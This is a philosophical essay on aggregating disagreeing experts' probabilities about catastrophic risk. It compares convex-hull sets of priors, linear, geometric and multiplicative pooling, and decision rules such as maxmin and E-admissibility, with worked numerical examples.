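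1. To suspend judgment between two probability functions is to rule out neither of them for use in inquiry and decisions.
2. Someone who suspends judgment between two views should not rule out potential resolutions of the conflict between them.
3. Every weighted average of two probability functions is a potential resolution of their conflict.
4. Therefore, someone who suspends judgment between two probability functions should rule out none of their mixtures.

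The first premise allows a person to have no single credence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, Levi thought it was sometimes rational to make no determinate probability judgment.

The second premise reflects his account of how people should change their minds. If an inquirer is certain that a claim is false, she would see going straight to believing it as adopting an error. She should first give up her certainty and then let further inquiry settle the matter. If a group adopts only the set {0.1, 0.5} and later wants to settle on 0.3, it would have to adopt a number it had excluded, while a group that started from the hull would only have to drop the other numbers.

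Stewart and Ojea Quintana themselves raise the objection that consensus in Levi's sense keeps what everyone agrees on, and both experts agree in rejecting 0.3. They answer that the hull expresses a weaker attitude than the set of the experts' own functions, because it excludes fewer functions. This answer is incomplete, since the weakest attitude excludes nothing and leads to vacuous bounds. A better reply is that each expert rejects the other's number as firmly as she rejects the mixtures, so neither can suspend judgment without admitting something she rejects. How much more to admit depends on the third premise.

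Levi accepts the third premise because weighted averages have "all the earmarks of potential resolutions of the conflict". Stewart and Ojea Quintana prove a theorem that could support him. It concerns formulas that calculate a compromise probability for each event from the experts' probabilities for that event alone, using the same calculation for every event. The formulas must also produce a genuine probability function whatever the experts' opinions are. If there are at least three mutually exclusive events, the hull contains exactly the compromises that such formulas can produce.

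Other compromises don't work event by event, though. Suppose the two experts above are considering two catastrophes, and each expert gives both the same probability and thinks they are independent. Geometric pooling with equal weights gives each catastrophe a probability of 0.25 and gives both together 0.0625, so it keeps them independent. The pooled function is outside the hull, because the only mixture that gives each catastrophe 0.25 gives both together 0.10. If any reasonable compromise counts as a potential resolution, the hull is too small. If only event-by-event compromises count, Levi needs a reason for that restriction. His argument supports including the mixtures better than it supports excluding other compromises.

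### Weights as credences about who is right

There is another way to reach the mixtures, which treats the weights as credences. Suppose an official thinks that exactly one of two experts is right, in the sense that she would adopt that expert's probabilities if she knew which one it was. Let w be her credence that it is expert 1. Her probability for any event A must then be

p(A) = w·p₁(A) + (1 − w)·p₂(A).

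If a decision maker gives weight w to one expert's probability and 1 − w to another's, her own probability is a mixture of the two. If she has no opinion about w, she cannot exclude any value from 0 to 1, and her set of priors is the convex hull of the two experts' probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares a set of probability functions to a committee whose members each hold one opinion. In those terms, a mixture is the opinion of a chair who doesn't know which member to trust.

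This argument is easier to accept than Levi's, but Levi can't use it in this form, because he doesn't think a credence can be the true one. It also requires an account of what makes an expert right. When experts disagree about the bias of a coin, the right expert is the one who has the bias correct. For human extinction, the right expert might be the one with the best model of the danger, but then all of the experts might be wrong, and the official would need a probability function for that case too. She also probably has some opinion about w. If she thinks each expert has at least a 20% chance of being right, her set runs from 0.18 to 0.42 instead of 0.1 to 0.5, which excludes both experts' own probabilities.

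### Two independent catastrophes

The first argument against including the mixtures concerns independence. Below are the two experts' probabilities for the two catastrophes, their equal-weight mixture and, for comparison, a probability function that gives each catastrophe 0.3 and treats them as independent.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Even mixture | Independent at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First catastrophe | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
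| Second catastrophe | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| At least one | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Second, given the first | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.30 |

Both experts think that the first catastrophe would make no difference to the probability of the second. Under the even mixture, it raises that probability from 0.30 to 0.43. In general, if both experts consider A and B independent, a mixture with weights w and 1 − w gives "A and B" a probability that differs from the product of its probabilities for A and B by

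w(1 − w)·(p₁(A) − p₂(A))·(p₁(B) − p₂(B)).

The difference is zero only if one expert has all the weight or the experts agree about at least one of the two events. It is positive if the same expert is more worried about both. A panel with one general pessimist and one general optimist therefore produces mixtures in which the two disasters are positively correlated, although neither expert thinks they are.

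The numbers come from Kyburg and Pittarelli (1992), in *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians*, where the two events are heads on two tosses of a biased coin. They argue that people often judge independence reliably, from basic knowledge about causes, and that independence makes large probability models much easier to compute. Even if every function in a set respects an independence judgment, the set's convex hull contains functions that don't. Mixing can also break conditional independence, where two variables are unrelated once a third is known. In another of their examples, the even mixture gives one combination of values for three variables a probability of about 0.067, but conditional independence requires 0.0625.

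They concede that there is no failure if the independence in the experts' numbers is only a coincidence of arithmetic.

Reading the weights as credences makes the 0.43 less strange. An official who gives each expert an even chance of being right should raise her credence in expert 2 from 0.50 to 0.83 once the first catastrophe happens, since expert 2 thought it five times as likely as expert 1 did. Her probability for the second catastrophe is then 0.83 × 0.5 + 0.17 × 0.1, or 0.43. It rises because the first catastrophe is evidence about which expert to trust, even though she still thinks the two catastrophes are independent given either expert's view.

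### Can someone who uses a mixture lose money?

Kyburg and Pittarelli also try to show that mixtures are costly. An agent believes that a coin has a fixed chance of heads, p, somewhere between 0.1 and 0.5, and that its tosses are independent. She sets her prices by the even mixture of the two extremes, which gives two heads a probability of 0.13 and heads followed by tails 0.17. An opponent sells her a ticket for $13 that pays $100 on two heads. He also buys a ticket from her for $25.50 that pays $150 on heads followed by tails. Both prices are fair according to the mixture, but the opponent's expected gain in dollars is

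−250p² + 150p − 12.5.

This is zero if p is 0.1 or 0.5 and positive for every value in between, with a maximum of $10 at p = 0.3. Kyburg and Pittarelli call such an agent "booked in expectation", by analogy with a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss.

Functions in the original set also fail this test. Suppose the agent sets her prices by treating the tosses as independent with a 0.3 chance of heads. The opponent reverses the trades, buying the ticket on two heads from her for $9 and selling her the ticket on heads followed by tails for $31.50. If the true chance of heads is p, his expected gain is 250(p − 0.3)² dollars, which is positive unless p = 0.3 and is $10 at p = 0.1 and p = 0.5. Assuming independence doesn't protect her, because the loss comes from quoting a single price when she doesn't know the chance.

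The argument also works only against someone who picks one mixture from the hull and trades on it. An agent who sets her prices by the bounds of the whole hull would pay at most $1 for the first ticket and ask at least $37.50 for the second, so the opponent has no deal to offer. In *Probability Logic and Logical Probability*, Levi (2007) makes the related point that fair betting rates need not exist for someone whose probabilities are indeterminate.

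### Knowing that the truth is one of two values

In other examples, the values between the experts' numbers are known to be wrong. Kyburg and Pittarelli describe a die whose maker has favoured either 1 over 2 or 2 over 1, so the chance of a 1 is either 1/12 or 3/12. Any probability from 1/12 to 3/12 gives reasonable odds for a single bet on 1, but over a long series of bets, only the odds based on one of the two extremes will break even.

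Elkin gives a similar example. If a group learns that a coin's bias towards heads is either exactly 0.6 or exactly 0.7, he thinks it should adopt only those two values, because the hull would add information the group doesn't have. For groups that don't want to require convexity, he offers a rule that returns only the union of the members' opinions.

These cases do show that the hull is the wrong set if its members are hypotheses about the coin, because nobody should treat 0.65 as a possible bias after learning that it isn't one. The objection therefore applies to anyone who reads a set of priors as the set of possible true distributions, as Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest for statistical problems.

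The hull is more defensible if its members are credences. Suppose the probability functions cover the coin's bias as well as its tosses, and one expert is certain that the bias is 0.6 while the other is certain that it is 0.7. Both give a bias of 0.65 a probability of zero, and so does every mixture, because the hull preserves linear agreements. The number 0.65 appears only as a credence that the next toss will land heads, which is sensible for someone who finds both biases equally likely. She would give two heads in a row a probability of 0.425, the average of 0.36 and 0.49, whereas the probability for a coin with a bias of 0.65 is 0.4225. An analyst who records only the experts' probabilities for the next toss loses this distinction. So does one who collects only their probabilities of extinction, though extinction has no counterpart to the long series of bets that makes the die example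 persuasive.

### Paying for irrelevant information

*Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*, by Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, gives an example in which the loss of independence leads to a bad decision. Two medical experts disagree about whether a patient has an allergy and about whether it will be sunny, but both think the allergy and the weather are independent. Treatment 1 is worth 1 if the patient has no allergy and 0 otherwise, and treatment 2 is the reverse. A third option, the weather plan, gives treatment 2 if it is sunny and treatment 1 if it is cloudy, for a fee of 0.01.

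| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of allergy | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Probability of sun | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Probability of allergy and sun | 0.08 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Expected utility of treatment 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Expected utility of treatment 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Expected utility of the weather plan | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Both experts regard the weather as medically irrelevant, and neither would choose the weather plan, yet it is the best option under an even mixture of their probabilities. Seidenfeld and colleagues conclude that the set containing only the experts' own probabilities, unlike its convex hull, captures what the experts agree on.

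The defence that worked for the two catastrophes is much weaker here. An official who assumes that one of the two experts is right about everything would trust expert 2 more about the allergy after a sunny day. But a doctor's success at forecasting the weather is little evidence of her skill with allergies. Someone who weighted the doctors equally on each question separately would give both the allergy and the sun 0.5 and keep them independent. She would value the weather plan at 0.49 and reject it, but her probability function isn't in the hull. Each mixture in the hull uses the same weights for every subject, which makes sense for rival models of the whole world and less sense for a list of unrelated opinions.

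Seidenfeld and colleagues note that their example requires the decision-maker to commit to a plan in advance. Suppose she can instead choose a treatment now or pay 0.01 to learn the weather first. Paying is then inadmissible, with or without the mixtures, under the rules for sequential choice that they endorse and believe Levi endorses too. Learning the weather would leave the probability range for the allergy at 0.4 to 0.6, so she would face the same choice with slightly less money.

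The mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce raised the worry about independence with Levi in the 1970s, and Levi's reply fits this qualification. Levi says that when credences are indeterminate, we can only distinguish evidence that is relevant to a person's credal state from evidence that is not. In the example of the two catastrophes, the hull gives the second a probability of 0.1 to 0.5 whether or not the first has happened. The first is therefore irrelevant to the second in Levi's sense, even though the two are dependent under every proper mixture.

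This reply is enough for anyone who acts only on bounds. It doesn't fully answer the weather plan example, because Levi's own decision rule depends on the individual members of the set, and the plan is the best choice under some of them. In the 2007 paper, he leaves the objections of Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane for another occasion and says only that he still endorses convexity. Stewart and Ojea Quintana cite a later response by him.

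Leaving out the mixtures has few drawbacks by the standards of the pooling literature. The set of the experts' own probability functions satisfies the same pooling axioms as the convex hull, and it also preserves any independence judgments the experts share. Updating or marginalizing this set means doing the same to each function separately. Stewart and Ojea Quintana use the hull partly because it is customary, and they say their case for sets of probabilities does not depend on convexity.

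One of Kyburg and Pittarelli's complaints, about marginalization, applies to both the hull and the bare set. A man asks two professors whether Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California, and whether he is an extraterrestrial. One gives New Jersey 0.85 and the extraterrestrial hypothesis zero. The other gives New Jersey 0.9 and is certain that Nixon is an extraterrestrial. Anyone who sees only the probabilities for New Jersey will think the professors equally credible. Both sets give New Jersey a range of 0.85 to 0.9, whether or not the analyst knows their answers about extraterrestrials.

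### When the mixtures change a choice

Whether the mixtures matter in practice depends on the decision rule. Besides maxmin expected utility, there are three well-known rules for a set of priors C:

- The Hurwicz rule, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, gives each option the score α·(lowest expected utility in C) + (1 − α)·(highest expected utility in C) and picks the option with the highest score. The number α, between 0 and 1, expresses the decision-maker's caution. With α = 1, the rule is maxmin expected utility.
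- Maximality, which Walley favours, rejects an option if some other single option has a higher expected utility under every member of C. It admits all the rest.
- E-admissibility, Levi's rule, admits an option if it has the highest expected utility of all the available options under at least one member of C.

Maxmin and Hurwicz rank the options, whereas maximality and E-admissibility only divide them into admissible and inadmissible ones. In *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues compare maxmin, maximality and E-admissibility and prove that none leads to a Dutch book, which is a finite collection of bets that a rule would favour over not betting but that add up to a sure loss.

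Maxmin, Hurwicz and maximality permit the same options whether the set contains only the experts' probabilities or their whole convex hull. As in the shelter example, an option's expected utility under a mixture is a weighted average of the experts' expected utilities, so adding mixtures doesn't change its lowest or highest expected utility. Maxmin and Hurwicz use only those two quantities. For maximality, suppose option g has a higher expected utility than f according to every expert. Then g's advantage under any mixture is a weighted average of positive numbers, so g also does better under every mixture. The converse holds because the hull includes the experts' probabilities.

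Including the mixtures makes no difference to the choices of anyone who uses these three rules. The lost independence is also harmless, because the probability that both catastrophes happen runs from 0.01 to 0.25 with or without the mixtures, and the mixture's 0.13 never enters the calculation. The convexity of the set in Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem is no argument for including the mixtures, because the set without them would produce the same maxmin choices.

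E-admissibility is different. Suppose one expert gives an event a probability of 0.1 and another gives it 0.9. The decision-maker can take a bet on the event, which pays 1 unit of utility if it happens and 0 otherwise; a bet against it, which pays 1 if it doesn't and 0 otherwise; or a sure 0.6. The sure option might stand for a policy that does fairly well whether or not a disaster comes, and the bets for policies that do very well in one case and badly in the other.

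| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Even mixture | Worst in the hull | Best in the hull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on the event | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Bet against it | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Sure 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Expert 1 would bet against the event, expert 2 would bet on it, and neither would take the sure option. The sure option is best only for someone whose credence is between 0.4 and 0.6. E-admissibility therefore allows it if the set is the convex hull, but not if the set contains only the two experts' probabilities.

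Maxmin picks the sure option with either set, because its value of 0.6 is higher than each bet's minimum expected value of 0.1. Hurwicz scores each bet 0.9 − 0.8α, so it picks the sure option if α is greater than 0.375 and a bet if α is smaller. Maximality admits all three options, because no option is better than another according to both experts.

Like the sure option, the weather plan is worth the same to both medical experts, in this case 0.55. A maxmin decision-maker will choose it over either treatment, whose worst case is 0.40, even if she has removed every mixture from her set. So Seidenfeld and colleagues' example is a reason to drop the mixtures only for someone who uses E-admissibility or a similar rule, while for a maxmin decision-maker it is an objection to maxmin itself.

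Even under E-admissibility, adding mixtures to the set can't change a choice between two options, such as building shelters and doing nothing. If f is at least as good as g under some mixture, it is at least as good under at least one expert's probabilities, because a weighted average of negative numbers is negative. The two sets can give different results only when there is a third option, typically a compromise that every expert ranks second.

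With three or more options, any difference between two sets can matter. Suppose the decision-maker admits exactly the options that are best under some member of the set. Seidenfeld and colleagues show that for every probability function p, there is then a list of options for which the admissible choices reveal whether p is in the set. For a yes-or-no event and p = 0.5, the list is a bet that pays 1 if the event occurs, a bet that pays 1 if it doesn't, and a sure 0.5. More generally, if p gives every state a positive probability, one option pays the smallest of those probabilities whatever happens. For each state s, another option pays that amount divided by p(s) if s occurs and nothing otherwise. All these options have the same expected utility under p, but under any other probability function at least one of the bets is better than the constant option. The constant option is therefore admissible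 exactly when p is in the set.

### Is the compromise a mistake?

Kyburg and Pittarelli regard the extra options that become admissible under the hull as a defect. In their example with three actions, the second is worth 3.56 to one expert, who prefers the third at 4.38, and 2.94 to the other, who prefers the first at 3.13. Neither expert would choose the second action, but it is best under an even mixture of their probabilities. Someone who uses the hull therefore has to treat all three actions as admissible, which Kyburg and Pittarelli call unnecessary indecisiveness.

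They also appeal to Leonard Savage's rule for groups, which picks the action that keeps the largest loss of any member as small as possible. A member's loss is how much less she expects from the action than from her favourite. They argue that an action can be best under a mixture and still fail Savage's test.

Savage's rule gives the opposite result in the example with the sure 0.6. Each expert thinks the sure option is worth 0.3 less than her favourite bet, while each bet is worth 0.8 less than the other according to one of the experts. The rule therefore picks the sure option, using only the experts' own opinions. Adding the mixtures wouldn't change this choice, because an option's shortfall from the best option under a mixture is never larger than the largest of its shortfalls under the experts' probabilities.

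Excluding the compromise can also be bad for a cautious person. E-admissibility is only the first step of Levi's decision theory, and Schervish and colleagues mention that he then applies further considerations, such as security. Suppose security means the lowest expected utility over the set. With the hull, all three options pass the first step, and security then selects the sure 0.6. With the bare set, the first step eliminates the sure option, so the decision-maker must take one of the two bets, each of which is worth only 0.1 according to one of the experts. Whether the experts' agreement that the sure option isn't best should outweigh this drawback depends partly on Pareto arguments, which concern what a group may do when its members are unanimous.

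A compromise option isn't always worth keeping available. Schervish and colleagues consider the same kind of choice, between a sure 0.4, a bet that pays 1 if an event occurs, and a bet that pays 1 if it doesn't, where the event's probability is anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. Maxmin picks the sure option, since either bet's expected payoff could be as low as 0.25. E-admissibility rejects it whether or not the set includes the probabilities between 0.25 and 0.75, because under every probability at least one of the bets has an expected payoff of 0.5 or more. Maximality permits it, because neither bet has an expected payoff above 0.4 throughout the range. But tossing a fair coin to choose between the bets gives an expected payoff of 0.5 whatever the event's probability, so a decision-maker who can do that has no reason to accept 0.4.

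Allowing such randomised choices makes the rules agree more closely. Schervish and colleagues re-establish Walley's result that maximality and E-admissibility then permit the same options, provided the set of priors is closed and convex, as the hull is. By the minimax theorem, a maxmin choice is then also best under at least one member of the hull. In the example with the sure 0.6, one such member is the even mixture. A maxmin decision-maker who excludes mixtures from the set because no expert holds them will still take the sure option, as someone with a credence of 0.5 would.

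## Can the best-supported probability lie outside the experts' range?

Every probability of catastrophe in the hull lies between the experts' lowest and highest estimates, so the hull meets the boundedness condition that Elkin used to rule out vacuous bounds. The condition assumes that the experts' combined evidence never supports a probability outside that range. This assumption can fail even when two experts agree exactly.

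### Two experts at 5%

Suppose two experts start with the same prior of 1% for some catastrophe. Each studies a different piece of evidence without seeing the other's, and each arrives at 5%. The hull of their reports is the single point 5%.

The calculation is easiest in odds, where a probability p has odds of p/(1 − p). A probability of 1% has odds of 1/99, and 5% has odds of 1/19, so each piece of evidence multiplied the odds by 99/19, or about 5.2. Someone with both pieces would multiply the prior odds by 5.2 twice, which gives odds of about 0.274, or a probability of 21.5%.

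An analyst who sees only the reports can get the same answer if she knows the prior:

combined odds = o₁ · o₂ / o₀ = (1/19) · (1/19) · 99 ≈ 0.274.

Here o₁ and o₂ are the odds the experts report and o₀ is the odds of their shared prior. She divides by o₀ because each report includes the prior, so the product counts it twice. With n experts she divides n − 1 times, and a third independent report of 5% would bring the result to 59%. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) gives the two-report formula and three conditions for it. Both reports must be calibrated, meaning that events an expert gives 5% happen 5% of the time. Both experts must have used the same prior. Their observations must be independent of each other both if the catastrophe is coming and if it isn't.

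With two experts, the combined probability falls within the range of their reports only if the shared prior does too. If both reports are above the prior, the combined probability is higher than both, and if both are below it, it is lower than both. The combined probability can fall outside even a wide range. For example, with a prior of 1%, reports of 2% and 40% combine to 57%.

The hull goes wrong because it violates individualwise Bayesianity, the axiom about evidence that only one expert receives. Before either expert sees any evidence, the hull is the single point 1%. After the first expert updates on her evidence, it runs from 1% to 5%, and after the second updates on his, it is the single point 5%. His evidence is as strong as hers, yet it does not change the upper probability. Stewart and Ojea Quintana report that Dietrich and List use this axiom to argue for multiplicative pooling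 when experts have private information, and favour geometric pooling when everyone has the same information. The multiplicative pool gives 21.5% here if its calibrating function assigns the catastrophe 99%, which cancels one of the two copies of the prior.

Stewart and Ojea Quintana welcome the failure because private evidence isn't common ground. They add that a group could treat some members as a source of information on a topic, but that this would require a richer representation. Their defence is fair for people who are about to share their evidence, since both experts then move to 21.5% and the hull moves with them. It is less helpful to an official who receives only the two experts' probabilities, without their evidence.

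### When the experts share their evidence

Now suppose that both experts read the same report, and it moved each of them from 1% to 5%. The evidence supports 5%, which is the only probability in the hull. The odds formula would give 21.5% because it counts the report twice. If ten people had read the report and made the same update, the formula would give a probability above 99.99%.

Sharing evidence doesn't always keep the answer inside the range, however. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, discuss a case from the philosopher David Christensen in which a doctor works out a drug dosage and is 97% confident in it, allowing for her own mistakes. An equally qualified colleague independently reaches 96% confidence in the same dosage. The first doctor should clearly become more confident, because it is unlikely that both made mistakes and still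 arrived at the same dosage. Averaging the two probabilities would lower her confidence instead. Easwaran and colleagues call this increase in confidence synergy. Their rule, Upco, multiplies the two doctors' odds and gives 99.9%.

The doctors doubt their own reasoning, and a second opinion can remove that kind of doubt. An expert who puts the probability of a catastrophe at 5% may have no such doubts and be uncertain only about what will happen. If a colleague reasons from the same evidence to the same 5%, she then has no reason to change her estimate. Boundedness is therefore safest when the experts share their evidence and their remaining uncertainty is about the world.

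Staying within the experts' range is also safe when the reports describe alternatives of which only one applies. Tammet and colleagues point out that the correct combination is then a weighted average, with each weight equal to the probability of that alternative. The official who thinks that exactly one expert has the right model, but doesn't know which, is in this situation.

### Pools that leave the range

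The unanimity axiom counted in the hull's favour, but Easwaran and colleagues reject a similar condition as a rule for learning from others, because under that condition a colleague's agreement can never be evidence.

Plain Upco has its own hidden assumption, that a report of 50% is uninformative and anything lower is evidence against the event. For two reports of 5% it gives 0.28%, which is below the 1% from which both experts started, even though each found a reason to worry. Easwaran and colleagues correct for this with a break-even point, the probability at which a report is treated as uninformative. In their example, three friends in Southern California, where the sun shines on 80% of days, each put sunshine on Saturday at 80%. Plain Upco would raise this to 98%. With a break-even point of 80% it stays at 80%, since nobody has learned anything specific about Saturday. Setting the break-even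 point at 1% for the two experts gives 21.5% again. Easwaran and colleagues offer Upco as a simple substitute for full Bayesian updating, and say that it won't give reasonable results in every case.

According to *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024), laypeople can sometimes use Upco to resolve disagreements between experts, as the official needs to do. The same paper credits Dietrich with showing that, when the opinions are about objective chance, the rule in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own. It is less clear how the rule applies to extinction, because it is hard to say what the objective chance of an unrepeatable event would be.

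In a related technique called extremizing, forecasters average the logarithms of the reported odds and multiply the average by a number greater than one, which pushes the result away from 50%. Tammet and colleagues report that this improved scores in forecasting tournaments in two studies from 2014. But for catastrophes with a low prior, it can move the estimate in the wrong direction. For example, a factor of 1.5 turns two reports of 5% into an estimate of 1.2%.

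### Generated and interpreted estimates

In *Characterizing and Aggregating Agent Estimates*, Parunak, Brueckner and colleagues ask which kinds of estimate call for a pooling method whose result can fall outside the hull. They use a distinction between generated and interpreted estimates drawn by two of the co-authors, Lu Hong and Scott Page. A generated estimate is a noisy measurement of some quantity, such as a thermocouple's temperature reading. An interpreted estimate is one the forecaster derives from the features of the problem that she happens to attend to.

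In one model of generated estimates, an event happens if an underlying quantity plus a random shock passes a threshold, and each forecaster reads the quantity with some error. The best group forecast comes from averaging the readings. It lies between the individual forecasts but need not be their average. In one example, the forecasts are 1/2 and 1/4, and the best group forecast is 1/3, whereas the average is 3/8.

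For interpreted estimates, they consider an outcome that depends on five factors, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The outcome is good if at least three factors are 1. Three forecasters each look at a different factor and see 1, 1 and 0, and nobody sees the other two. A forecaster who saw a 1 needs at least two more from the other four factors, which has probability 11/16. The forecaster who saw the 0 needs at least three from the other four, which has probability 5/16. Someone who knew all three observations would need only one of the two hidden factors to be 1, and would report 3/4, which is higher than every forecaster's probability and every mixture of them.

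The odds formula also gives the wrong answer in this example. With a prior of 1/2 it gives 11/16, and the error arises because the factors are independent of each other but stop being independent once the outcome is known. If the outcome was good and one factor was 0, the others are more likely to have been 1. So an analyst can know that the answer lies outside the range without having a formula that gives it.

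Parunak and colleagues tested the idea on about 165 people who forecast world events in a programme funded by the U.S. intelligence community. They compared averages with a voting rule in which each forecaster votes for the outcome she thinks most likely and the vote shares become the group's probabilities. Over 7,038 pooled forecasts on 99 questions, the vote's probabilities fell outside the hull eight times and favoured the correct outcome each time. They acknowledge that this would happen by luck about one time in ten. The evidence is probably weaker than that, because they pooled the forecasts daily, so some of the eight may concern the same question.

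### The accuracy argument for staying inside

Elkin defends boundedness by saying that the members agree by default that the warranted opinion lies within their range. He also cites evidence that groups tend to "bracket the truth". The first point fails for the two experts at 5%, who each think that half of the evidence warrants 5%. On the second point, the best-known successes of group judgment are estimates of quantities. In 1907 Francis Galton reported on a contest to guess the weight of an ox, in which the average guess was 1,197 pounds and the true weight was 1,198. Such guesses resemble generated estimates, and for those it is right to look within the range.

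A stronger defence comes from Pettigrew (2016), in *On the accuracy of group credences*. He measures the inaccuracy of a credence by a scoring rule, such as the squared distance between the credence and the truth, where the truth counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The rule must be continuous and strictly proper, which means that everyone expects her own credence to be the least inaccurate. His argument has three premises:

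1. The epistemic value of a group's credences is their accuracy, measured by one such rule, summed over all the propositions in question.
2. If every member expects one credence function to be more accurate than another, the second cannot be the group's.
3. For any credence function outside the hull, there is one inside it that every member expects to be more accurate. For a function inside the hull, no alternative looks at least as accurate to everyone. (This is a theorem.)

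The group's credence function must therefore lie in the hull. In Pettigrew's example, three climate scientists have credences of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 in a particular rise in sea level. A group credence of 0.1 is ruled out because all three expect 0.2 to be more accurate. An expert with credence p expects a group credence of x to have a squared error of (x − p)² + p(1 − p). For the two experts at 5%, this is 0.075 at x = 0.215 and 0.048 at x = 0.05, so both would vote against 21.5%.

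But they would be voting without knowing each other's evidence. If the first expert learns that the second independently reached 5% from the same prior, her own credence becomes 21.5%, and she then expects 21.5% to be the most accurate figure. The same holds for the second expert, so the theorem now requires the group to adopt 21.5%. The argument shows that the group's credence should stay within the range of its members' credences at a given time, but not whether to use their credences from before or after they learn from each other.

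Pettigrew defends linear pooling for a group credence that summarises the members' opinions, which he distinguishes from one that summarises the knowledge spread among them. In his example, two historians working in separate archives each find one of two documents that would together prove a controversial theory, and each thinks it very unlikely that the other has found anything. The group's credence in the theory should be low if it summarises their opinions, but high if it summarises what they know between them. To reach the second kind of credence, Pettigrew suggests that the members learn each other's credences and update before pooling. An official deciding whether to build shelters presumably wants a credence that summarises the experts' knowledge.

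### Dangers that nobody on the panel considered

The experts can also all be wrong in the same direction. Suppose everyone on a panel considers the same two routes to a catastrophe, and their probabilities run from 2% to 10%. Suppose there is also a third route that nobody has thought of, independent of the others and with a probability of 5%. If the expert who said 10% is right about the two known routes, the total probability is 1 − 0.90 × 0.95, or 14.5%, which is above the experts' range. Pooling the reports can't correct this error, because none of them accounts for the third route.

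A panel drawn from one school of thought may also give a narrow range, because its members had the same teachers and use the same models, while experts in a neighbouring field would have given very different figures. The whole range may be too high, for example because people who choose to study a danger overrate it or all overlook the same safeguard, or it may be too low. Adding experts helps only if some of them think differently.

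An analyst can allow for the unforeseen by assigning probability ε to the whole panel being mistaken, and letting the catastrophe have any probability from 0 to 1 in that case. With ε at 5%, the range of 2% to 10% becomes 1.9% to 14.5%. But the experts' reports don't determine ε, so the new bounds depend on the analyst's own judgment of the panel.

### Which case do surveys of catastrophic risk resemble?

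A survey that asks only for a final probability leaves out the experts' priors and the overlap in their evidence, which matter most here. The table shows how much they matter for two calibrated experts who both report 5%. In the middle column, half of each expert's evidence, measured by the change in log odds, comes from a source they share.

| Shared prior | Same evidence | Half shared | Independent evidence |
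|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 27.6% | 73.5% |
| 1% | 5% | 10.7% | 21.5% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 5% | 3.5% | 2.4% |

Experts on human extinction mostly work from public arguments and published data, and many have read the same papers. They are therefore closer to the first column than to the last, and multiplying their odds as if each had separate evidence would probably be a much worse mistake than staying inside their range. They may still resemble Parunak and colleagues' interpreting forecasters, with one attending to the technology and another to the politics. In that case, the panel's combined knowledge could support a probability outside the range, but no one could calculate it from the reports alone.

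It is hard to tell which description is right. Easwaran and colleagues doubt that "having the same evidence" can be made precise. They imagine two chicken-sexers, who judge the sex of chicks by eye without being able to say how. Looking at the same chick, one is 70% sure it is male and the other is 90% sure. For all they know, they are responding to different cues. Two experts who have read the same literature on a catastrophe could be in the same position.

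Track records would help, but there are none for extinction forecasts. Parunak and colleagues could look for signs of interpretation only because their questions had been resolved, and even then they could not reliably sort individual forecasters into the two types. Resolved questions aren't always enough to choose a pooling rule either. Tammet and colleagues show that for reports of 0.3 and 0.8, the average gives 0.55, the geometric pool 0.57 and the multiplicative pool 0.63. All three count as a "yes", so a test that checks only yes-or-no answers can't distinguish the rules in this case.

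Pettigrew cites Robert Aumann's theorem that people who share a prior must reach the same credence once their credences are common knowledge and they have updated on them. If experts have known each other's figures for years and still differ widely, they probably don't share a prior, so the odds formula has no single prior to divide out. Surveys could reduce the uncertainty by asking for a baseline along with the final figure, or by letting the experts exchange their reasons and report again. The hull of the second-round probabilities would reflect evidence that had been private, but not a danger that none of the experts had thought of.

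## Does agreement among the experts justify admitting every weighting?

An official who is satisfied that the best-supported probability of a catastrophe lies within her experts' range must still decide whether to admit one list of weights, as a linear pool does, several, or all of them. Several theorems in economics connect this choice to the principle that she should respect whatever the experts agree on. The principle requires her set of priors to lie inside the hull, but it doesn't determine how much of the hull to include.

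### What unanimity rules out

Under the unanimity principle, also known as the Pareto condition, if every expert thinks option f is at least as good as option g, the official should too. Assume for now that she uses maxmin expected utility, that each expert has a single probability function, and that everyone shares her utility function, so they disagree only about the facts.

Unanimity then excludes every probability function outside the hull. The function (0.10, 0.30, 0.60) from the earlier example lies outside the hull of experts A, B and C. Suppose someone offers the government 0.50 for the ticket that pays 1 after a collapse and 3.5 after extinction. All three experts would sell it, because none expects it to cost more than 0.45. An official whose set includes the outside function must allow for an expected cost of 0.65, so under maxmin she refuses. A deal of this kind exists for every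 function outside the hull, since each one violates some linear judgment that the experts share.

An official who ranks options by their lowest expected utility will respect the experts' unanimous rankings whether she admits one weighting of their probabilities or all of them. If every expert ranks f at least as high as g, so does every weighted average of their probabilities. The lowest expected utility of f over any set of these averages is therefore at least as high as that of g.

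Crès, Gilboa and Vieille (2010), in *Aggregation of Multiple Prior Opinions*, prove a more general theorem in which each expert i may have a whole set of priors Cᵢ. They show that a Pareto-type condition holds exactly when the official's set has the form

C₀ = { λ₁p₁ + … + λₙpₙ : λ in Λ, each pᵢ in Cᵢ }.

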